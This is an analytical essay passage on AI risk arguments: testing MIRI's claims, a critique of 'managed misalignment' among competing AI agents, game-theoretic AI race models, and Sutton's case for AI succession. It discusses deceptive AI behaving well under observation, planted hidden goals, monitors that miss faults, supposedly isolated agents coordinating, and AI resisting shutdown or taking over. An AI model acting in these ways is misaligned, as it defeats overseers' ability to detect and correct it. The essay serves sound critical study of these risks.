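If an aligned AI and a deceptive one would both behave well, more good behaviour cannot settle the dispute. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a reply to the book from a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint that doom is unfalsifiable is reasonable when applied to the last step of MIRI's argument, because nobody can safely test whether an AI would take over by giving it the chance.

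Several of the earlier steps can be tested on systems that could not take over. Yudkowsky himself suggests deliberately creating the feared problems early, in a laboratory. He doubts that researchers will foresee all of the problems or that their solutions will carry over to more powerful systems. Both doubts are predictions that researchers can check with each new generation of models.

| What researchers can test | Result that would support MIRI | Result that would support gradual work |
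|---|---|---|
| Whether corrections last | Old failures return in more capable models | Corrections carry over to the next generation |
| Whether auditors can find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model | They find it less often as models improve | They find it as often or more often |
| Whether people can foresee failures | New kinds keep appearing, several at a time | Tests on earlier models predict most of them |
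| How much ability changes between checks | Large jumps within days or weeks | Small changes, with time to study each one |

The second test is the most direct, because the researchers who set it know the right answer. They can repeat it on every new model to see whether the auditors are keeping up. A goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so a good record could overstate how well auditors do in real cases. On present evidence, reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a worse way to find hidden goals. It is too early to know whether monitoring internal activity will make up for the loss.

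Even a perfect record on all four tests would come from systems that could not defeat their checkers. Each time the tests correctly predicted how the next generation would behave, people would have more reason to trust them for the one after. But the step to a system that could defeat its checkers might still differ from all the earlier steps, and the two sides disagree about how to respond to that doubt. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will not destroy humanity, and it has proposed an international agreement to prevent it. In the meantime, Bensinger and colleagues want governments to prepare an "off switch" for advanced AI development by tracking the necessary chips and confining the work to a few monitored sites. People who prefer gradual work have good reason to want the same preparations, because a plan to stop when the checks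 fail needs a way to make every developer stop.

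## A proposal to accept misalignment and set AI systems against one another

MIRI expects alignment to fail in practice, whereas Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment of any sufficiently general AI is mathematically impossible. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, proposes building many AI systems with different aims so that they keep one another in check.

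The researchers call their strategy "managed misalignment". It relies on AI agents with different objectives, a design they call "artificial agentic neurodivergence", borrowing a term used to describe human minds. For example, one agent maximises good outcomes, another follows rules whatever the consequences, and a third looks for novelty. The agents compete and cooperate without a central manager, because a manager would be one more agent that nobody could fully control. If one system becomes harmful, the others are meant to counterbalance it, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

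### From unprovable statements to misaligned machines

The mathematical argument has two parts. The first starts from Gödel's theorem about true but unprovable statements. In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues explain that an AI able to run any program would come across such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which could make its behaviour unpredictable. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, avoids the problem because a fixed method can settle every statement in it, but they think a system limited to it would be too weak for general intelligence. They also think adding a controlling system doesn't help, because that system would be incomplete too, much as in Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors.

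An AI that cannot prove something will not necessarily do harm. An AI that runs a hospital pharmacy may be unable to prove some truths about whole numbers, but it can still refuse every prescription above the safe dose. If it cannot settle a question that matters, it can ask a pharmacist. Gödel's theorem is about what a formal theory can prove, while universality is about what a computer can run. A computer that can run almost any program can still run one of them consistently, as a laptop does when its spreadsheet adds up the same column the same way every day.

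The second part uses the halting problem. An agent could simulate a Turing machine, settling on one constant answer if the machine halts and changing its answers forever if it doesn't. A program that could always determine whether such an agent would settle could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This proof is sound, but it is about whether an agent's answers become stable, not whether the agent is aligned. An agent that settles on telling everyone to drink bleach is stable but harmful, while one that answers "Will it rain tomorrow?" should never settle, because the weather changes. Like the 2021 containment proof, the result also rules out only a method that works for every agent. It supports the claim that nobody can verify alignment in general, but neither part of the argument establishes Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' conclusion that misalignment itself is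 inevitable.

Unpredictability does sometimes amount to misalignment, because predictability can be part of what people want. Pilots want the same lever to have the same effect every time, so an autopilot that varied its response would fail them even if no single response was dangerous. Courts want identical cases treated alike. In many other cases, people can get what they want without predictability. A taxi driver who tosses a coin to choose between two safe routes still gets the passenger home.

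Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI's behaviour. If that were true, their remedy would fail, since it depends on agents steering one another. A group of agents is also a computer program, so no general method could prove that every such group would stay balanced. The journal article offers only "some degree of soft controllability". That is a reasonable aim, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer ten systems to one, and a single well-tested system might also achieve it.

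The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI systems cannot be forced into full alignment with each other either, so people will be able to find allies among them. But copies of the same program agree about everything. Even if the systems disagree, people need one that is on their side and strong enough to help.

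### Ten debates, with provocateurs

To test the idea, the team had language models debate ten ethical questions, including whether to ban factory farming, whether to allow euthanasia in any circumstance of suffering, and whether to restrict free speech to fight misinformation. They ran the debates with two groups. The models took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

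The first group consisted of models the team classed as proprietary, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A human expert in AI ethics joined them as a provocateur, with instructions to question the value of human life, express frustration and try to change the models' opinions. The second group consisted of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Two of them acted as the provocateurs, with Mistral-OpenOrca arguing aggressively against putting humans first and TinyLlama proposing extreme solutions, such as letting AI govern in order to protect nature.

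Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that the proprietary models stayed positive in tone and rarely changed their opinions. The open models changed theirs much more often, usually under the influence of the two contrarians. When the team grouped comments by meaning, the proprietary debates produced at most five clusters and the open ones more than 12. The team interprets this variety as resilience, because a group with many opinions is less likely to converge on a harmful one.

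The comparison can't show that openness caused the difference. The proprietary models faced a human provocateur, while the open models faced two AI provocateurs, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that having two probably contributed to the open models' greater variability. The results also list about twice as many open models as proprietary ones, and more speakers tend to produce more clusters. If the provocateurs' comments counted towards the total, as seems likely, their extreme proposals would have raised it further. A fair test would give both groups the same provocateur and the same number of speakers.

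The "proprietary" and "open" labels are also doubtful. The proprietary group included LLaMA, whose weights Meta publishes, and the human influenced LLaMA more easily than any other model in that group. Another LLaMA model is on the supplement's list of open models. That list omits Mistral-OpenOrca, one of the two contrarians, and openchat, the open model they influenced most. This makes the experiment hard to repeat from the description.

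### How the team measured a change of opinion

Nobody asked the models before and after each debate what they thought. The team instead calculated an Opinion Stability Index for each comment:

OSI = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

Each part of the index is close to 1 if little has changed. The first compares the comment's meaning with that of up to seven recent comments in the conversation. The second compares the complexity of its text with that of the previous comment, and the third does the same for emotional tone. If the index falls below a threshold, the comment counts as a change of opinion.

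Suppose a model has argued mildly against euthanasia and now makes the same argument at greater length and more cheerfully. It might score 0.8 for meaning, 0.5 for complexity and 0.3 for tone, which gives an index of 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, this would count as a change of opinion even though the model's answer is the same. The meaning score is also flawed because it compares the model with the conversation rather than with its own earlier view, so a model that held its position while everyone else moved away from it would look unstable.

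Each topic has its own threshold, which is the median score minus half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the scores are spread evenly around the median, the threshold is exactly the 25th percentile, so a quarter of the comments fall below it however steady the opinions are. The team kept the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, which prevents this in very stable debates but not in the others.

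The team counted a change as a provocateur's work if, for example, a model's comment came soon after the provocateur's and was similar in meaning. But a model that repeats a proposal in order to reject it will also use similar language. The team itself checked a sample of the debates and did not report using outside judges. The open models' comments were clearly more varied, but it is uncertain how many reflect a real change of mind.

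### Why opinions are weak evidence about actions

Even a perfect measure of the models' opinions would reveal little about what they would do with real power. A model in a debate is arguing because it was asked to, and its arguments have no consequences. It has no opportunity to steal money or break into servers, and it gains nothing by deceiving anyone. The methods section describes a simulated world with resources and possible conflicts, but the reported results cover only what the models wrote.

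An agent's choices can also depend on details unrelated to its opinions. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) found that agents built on language models usually respond much more strongly than people do to how options are presented. A model that defended human welfare in a debate might still choose badly when a website highlights a worse option. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* notes that managed misalignment remains untested for AI systems that control infrastructure or make medical decisions.

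The experiment also tested influence in only one direction, with provocateurs pushing ordinary models towards extreme views. King's College London argues, plausibly, that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned, but the debates did not test this. To find out whether diversity makes correction easier, researchers would have to start with a harmful model and see whether the others could correct or stop it. The finding that two contrarians could sway most of a group is at least as worrying as it is reassuring.

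The team's interpretation changed between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint's abstract called closed systems "more steerable", and its conclusion described proprietary models as more sensitive to human attempts to change their opinions. The journal version describes the open models as more steerable.

### Ten agents and one shared flaw

The argument for using many agents depends on the claim that if the agents are independent and have "orthogonal" (unrelated) objectives, the chance that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of n agents has a chance p of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. For ten agents with a 10% chance each, that is one in ten billion. The claim was in the main text of the preprint and is now in the supplement.

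The result changes if something can affect all the agents at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance, s, of a shared cause that makes every agent harmful. The chance that all n agents are harmful is then s + (1 − s)pⁿ, which cannot fall below 1%, however many agents people add.

| Number of agents | All harmful, if independent | All harmful, with a 1% shared cause | At least one harmful, if independent |
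|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 41% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | just over 1% | 65% |

With ten agents, a shared cause of failure that seems unlikely still makes it about 100 million times more probable that all of them will fail. Almost all of the risk then comes from that cause, so adding an eleventh agent would barely reduce the risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause would roughly halve it.

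Shared causes are easy to find. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that common biases in training data may explain why the proprietary models resembled one another. Agents with different instructions may run on the same underlying network, so one successful attack could work on all of them. Giving agents different objectives doesn't remove the problem either because, under instrumental convergence, agents with unrelated goals might all seek the same computers.

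The proposal also undermines the agents' independence by design, because a good agent can correct a bad one only if agents can influence one another. But if others can talk an agent out of a harmful plan, they can probably also talk it into one. The more open to influence the agents are, the less the formula pⁿ applies to them. Intending to isolate agents does not guarantee independence either. In August, METR's inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had coordinated.

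It may not take all ten agents to cause a disaster, either. The last column of the table shows that adding agents raises the chance that at least one is harmful. This doesn't matter if the other nine can always stop it, but if a single agent could release a dangerous virus before the others reacted, ten agents would be worse than one. If any five of the ten could overpower the rest, the chance of having at least five harmful agents would be about 1 in 600 even with full independence, which is much lower than 10% but much higher than one in ten billion.

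Diversity among monitors can still help, because a monitor from a different company, trained on different data, may notice something that a copy of the monitored system would miss. Researchers can measure how much it helps by showing several monitors the same planted faults and counting how often they all miss one. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults, a joint miss rate of 1% means their failures are independent, while a joint rate of 9% means the second monitor adds very little.

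### Accepting misalignment while reducing harm

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that AI systems will be misaligned, but they don't accept whatever harm follows. Senior author Hector Zenil denies that the result makes AI safety hopeless or means that people should let systems behave however they want, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help*. He calls the experiment a proof of principle, not "a finished governance blueprint". The article also recommends that companies disclose how they constrain their models and avoid relying on a single approach to alignment. Someone resigned to the risk would have no reason to make these recommendations or to design agents that restrain each other.

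Managed misalignment is closer to the British nuclear regulator's idea of tolerating a risk than to resignation. But the regulator refuses some risks altogether, whereas the proposal sets no such limit. It doesn't specify how harmful an agent may be before people must remove it, or what they should do if the agents stop balancing one another.

The team may see less need for such a limit because they consider human misuse the main danger. They argue that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm humanity because it has no evolutionary history of survival and competition. But as MIRI argues, an AI needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. And if misuse is the main danger, a variety of easily influenced models is a doubtful defence, since a criminal needs only one that agrees to help. Dolan notes that diversity among AI systems does not stop people from exploiting them.

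## Whether competition forces developers to build unsafe AI

People who think somebody will build advanced AI whatever the danger usually point to competition. A developer who stops loses ground to those who don't, so even a worried developer may continue and take fewer precautions than it would like. The strength of this argument depends on what each competitor stands to gain and lose, which game theorists have tried to work out.

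### The fastest team wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.

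Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

Suppose two hostile teams (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, and both know it. If the leader chose total safety, it would score 0.5, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.6. To secure the win, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster.

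With e = 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.8. The follower could still win by dropping its own safety level to 0.4, but its expected payoff would be 0.4, the same as if it let the leader win. The chance of disaster is now 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Averaging over all possible capabilities with µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

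| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, hostility between teams and extra teams both make the race more dangerous. Extra teams do not add danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Surprisingly, more information can also make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's capability gains little on average by cutting corners, whereas a leader that can see a close follower has to cut corners to stay ahead.

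The model shows how competition can make AI less safe than it could be, but it assumes that any team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. If nobody could align the AI, s would be 0 for every team, every race would end in disaster and no team would gain anything by winning. The teams also cannot stay out of the race, and a disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's success. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that the model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest.

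### A game in which players can refuse to build

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the decision developers face. Two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, they share the gains and get 3 each. But building causes a catastrophe with probability p, in which case everyone gets −100 instead.

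If p is zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whether the rival holds back (10 instead of 5) or builds (3 instead of 0). But when both build, each gets 3, and they would each have gotten 5 if both had held back.

A risk of catastrophe changes the first comparison. If the rival holds back and the chance of catastrophe is p, a lone builder expects 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This is more than the 5 from holding back only if p is below about 4.5%. Above that, a player who trusts the rival to hold back will hold back too.

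If the rival builds, however, building is the better choice for any p below 100%, because it gives 3(1 − p) − 100p, while holding back gives −100p. The argument "if we don't build it, someone else will" relies on this reasoning, since the danger exists either way and a player who builds at least gets a share of the gains.

But it assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful, because two builders have to hurry and there are two systems that could go wrong. Suppose the second builder raises p from 10% to 15%. One player's expected results are then:

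| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −12.45 |

Holding back is now better whether or not the rival builds, so a selfish player would do it without any promise from the rival. Even an increase of 2.7 percentage points would be enough. If the two systems are equally risky and fail independently, building when the rival does is worthwhile only if each system's risk is below about 2.9%.

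### Why pessimism about alignment weakens the race

If p is above 4.5% and a second builder doesn't change it, the game is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will turn up. For the two developers, holding back together and building together are both equilibria. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt.

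How much trust the players need depends on p. In the two-player game, a player does better by holding back if it is at least this confident that its rival will too:

| Chance of catastrophe p | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.3% |

The pessimistic argument rests on two premises that are in tension, at least among developers who believe both: nobody can align advanced AI, and somebody will build it anyway. The more certain developers are that it can't be aligned, the higher they will put the probability that building it ends in disaster, and the weaker their reason to build it. At a probability of 100%, they would have nothing to gain by building it first.

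Other models give similar results. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for a race to become a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions, who wrote that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". His claim would be right if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good.

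Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to maximise safety. Under their formulas, two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty both race if they think catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, the outcome depends on trust. Both figures are lower if the winner gains a smaller advantage. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

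The two premises are only partly in tension. As Thorstad argued, an unaligned AI need not be catastrophic, so someone could be sure that alignment is impossible and still put p at 2%. Pessimism about alignment also makes restraint less attractive, because a pause that never leads to a safe system brings none of the benefits people are waiting for. If this lowers the value of mutual restraint in the two-player game from 5 to 1, a player gains by building alone at risks up to 8.2%, instead of 4.5%.

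Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same effect in a more detailed model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the disaster risk is a constant rate λ, and there are two cut-offs:

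- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If it moves at a tenth of that speed, the cut-offs rise to 0.9 and 1.8, so it takes a greater danger to make firms hold back. Hopeless safety research thus gives firms a reason to race, but a high enough risk of disaster outweighs it, even though these firms care only about their own profits.

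A third limit is that developers decide one step at a time. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how this can mislead them. In each round, an unsafe choice earns 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But unsafe choices add up to a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 times their chance of avoiding that loss. The safe pair does better if the final risk exceeds about 13%, even though the unsafe choice earns more in each round. A developer might refuse a single gamble with a 20% chance of catastrophe and still accept a long series of small gambles.

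### Builders who disagree about the danger

If alignment is impossible but the builders don't believe it, they would keep racing, and both premises of the pessimistic argument would be true. The two-player game leaves out this possibility because it gives the players the same p.

Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once countries think the disadvantages of artificial general intelligence outweigh the advantage of building it first. Still, they expect incentives to favour acceleration until each country knows the risks, knows that the others know them, and can coordinate on that basis. In their basic model, exactly one country always develops the technology, so the model cannot show that development is inevitable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests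 that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the danger they perceive, and leave the case where states' beliefs differ to later work. They argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. This is evidence of a trend, but states can become more concerned without agreeing on an estimate of p.

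Disagreement about the risk is dangerous even when most developers judge it correctly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly estimating it at less than 4.5%. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will see a reason to build alone.

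Developers may also trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. Suppose each of the two players thinks its own system has a 3% risk of catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% risk. If the rival holds back, building seems to be worth 6.7, compared with 5 for holding back too. If the rival builds, holding back seems to be worth −30, while joining the race seems to be worth about −14, assuming an even chance of finishing first and that only the first system matters. Each player concludes that it should build whatever the other does, though at least one of them is wrong about the risks, even if both are sincere.

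*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example. The United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers China's success as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about national survival will build, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk. If it became convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence, it would hold back, because building would carry a 100% risk and holding back a 20% risk. Confidence in their own safety work can keep competitors racing, but competitors who think alignment is impossible cannot have that confidence.

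This may help explain why people who publicly warn about AI also build it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. They could believe this and consistently keep building if they expected others to build AI anyway, or thought their own systems were safer than the alternatives. A reader of the essay suggested that someone running a company might also hope fast progress would save them from dying of old age. The payoffs would then be different for the person making the decision than for everyone else.

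### Restraint that a rival cannot see

The stronger part of Ash's argument concerns secrecy. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate deters attack. If building a superintelligence is the same as using it, a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the fear of losing does not affect the point at which the race becomes a stag hunt. That is correct, but the fear does increase how much the players need to trust each other. If being left behind gives a player −20 instead of 0 in the two-player game, the cut-off remains 4.5%, but at a 10% risk, the confidence a player needs in the other's restraint before holding back rises from 31% to 78%.

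Katzke and Futerman think countries could build the necessary trust. Verification need not be perfect, because a country only needs to be confident enough, and the worse a race would be, the less confidence it needs. They also expect a superintelligence project to require data centres too large to hide, though they grant that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make monitoring harder.

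In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it expects its rival to start racing if it does not. If new capabilities become visible only after a delay, a firm can hide its progress and build up a lead before its rival responds. When λ is between the two cut-offs, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cut-off, it is possible however long the delay, because the danger alone is reason enough not to race. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms think the risk is moderate.

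### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Advocates of racing usually assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If the winner could overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would endanger the democracy that racing was meant to defend.

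Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage. The winner might need a long lead, which a rival could shorten by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of racing together to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they think the prize is smaller.

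In the revised game, racing and holding back give the same payoff if the rival holds back, but racing still gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The change is therefore too small to rule out racing. However, these payoffs don't account for the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. Any further reduction in the payoff from racing alone would turn the game into a stag hunt.

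Some people treat the danger of misalignment as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. This makes sense if the leader will slow down and if alignment needs months rather than decades. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan also requires China not to start a war to prevent American dominance. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The competitive pressure that creates the lead also makes it hard to use for safety, as in the 2013 model, where a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

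Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They argue that nobody is in that position, because a rival's decision depends partly on what it sees others doing. A country that races because it expects its rival to race may therefore cause the rival to do so. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about China. In their judgement, China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel forced to try if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

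## The claim that advanced AI is inevitable and should be accepted

Race models treat building AI as a decision, even if competition pushes developers towards a bad one. Technological determinists think people have much less choice. They believe physics and economics determine which technologies a society ends up with, and that anyone who holds back only changes who builds them first. Some people who apply this view to AI look forward to the result, while others dread it but see no way to prevent it.

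### Mechanize and the roaring stream

The company Mechanize wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make its case for determinism. They say humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to imagine, who can choose a destination. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

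Their argument has four steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, and nobody chose that order.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, the next one soon follows, often from several inventors at once.
3. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to do without it fail.
4. AI that can replace workers entirely will give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

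Most of Barnett and colleagues' evidence concerns the second step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. A German and a British engineer ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole civilisations seem to follow the same pattern. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, the number zero and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

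For the fourth step, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner makes the work easier, but a person still has to be there. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same difference in almost every job, so they think companies that build only tools for workers will lose to companies that replace the workers. They don't discuss whether people could control machines able to do every job.

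### What parallel inventions show

If Hall had given up on aluminium in 1885, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult, who invented the same process independently. This is good evidence that no single inventor can prevent a technology, but weak evidence that people could not prevent one by agreement, because both men wanted to make aluminium and nobody was trying to stop them. Lists of independent inventions also leave out technologies that people decided not to pursue.

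Such a list also leaves out inventions that came later than they could have. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People had noticed similar effects for thousands of years without making use of them. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

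Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay claim by claim. The essay lists the wheel among inventions shared by distant civilisations, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. For example, they can build bigger shields without first making bigger arrows.

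A determinist could answer that carts did eventually reach Mexico. Drago objects that no observation could count against such a claim, because any missing technology might still arrive. Mechanize made the same complaint about MIRI. The third step has a similar weakness if people judge a technology's advantage only after seeing what a society did with it, since anything the society gave up will then seem not to have been decisive. A fair test would estimate the advantage first and then look at what people did.

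The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raises a different objection. He argues that humanity is not very good at acting together but could get better at it, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. The Mechanize essay assumes that humanity's ability to act together will stay roughly as it has been.

### Richard Sutton's argument for succession

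Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that AI, or people who have enhanced themselves with it, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
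2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first premise is true at present, but the argument needs the stronger claim that people without a common government cannot jointly refuse to build a superintelligence. The third premise depends on that claim. The second is plausible partly because "eventually" sets no date. The fourth fits relations between humans and chimpanzees better than relations among humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. How much power an intelligent system gains depends on what it wants and on what people let it control. Sutton therefore assumes that people will fail to keep control, which Yampolskiy and others have tried to prove.

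The conclusion would also be true in very different futures, including one where machines wiped out humanity and one where people gradually enhanced themselves and remained in charge. Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel accepted all four premises but still wanted to influence which future people get.

Sutton encourages people to welcome the change. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he would count building an intelligent machine as a great success in that effort. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, then planets, then life, which is now producing designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without knowing how they work, but a designer who understands a machine can change it on purpose. He thinks people are free to regard these beings as their offspring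 and be proud of them. He calls the current state of the world "pretty bad", and thinks people should not feel that being here first entitles them to have things their way. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports an earlier discussion in which he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

Sutton's point about understanding doesn't fit current AI systems, because developers train large networks without knowing in detail how they work. He considers language models a dead end, so he may have other machines in mind, but nobody has built those yet. Patel objected that kinship doesn't guarantee good values, since the Nazis were human too. He added that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer.

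Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on them, a point he called very important. If most people don't want AI to take over, a succession that happens anyway is not voluntary, and by Sutton's own standard they would have good reason to resist it.

### Developers who fear what they are building

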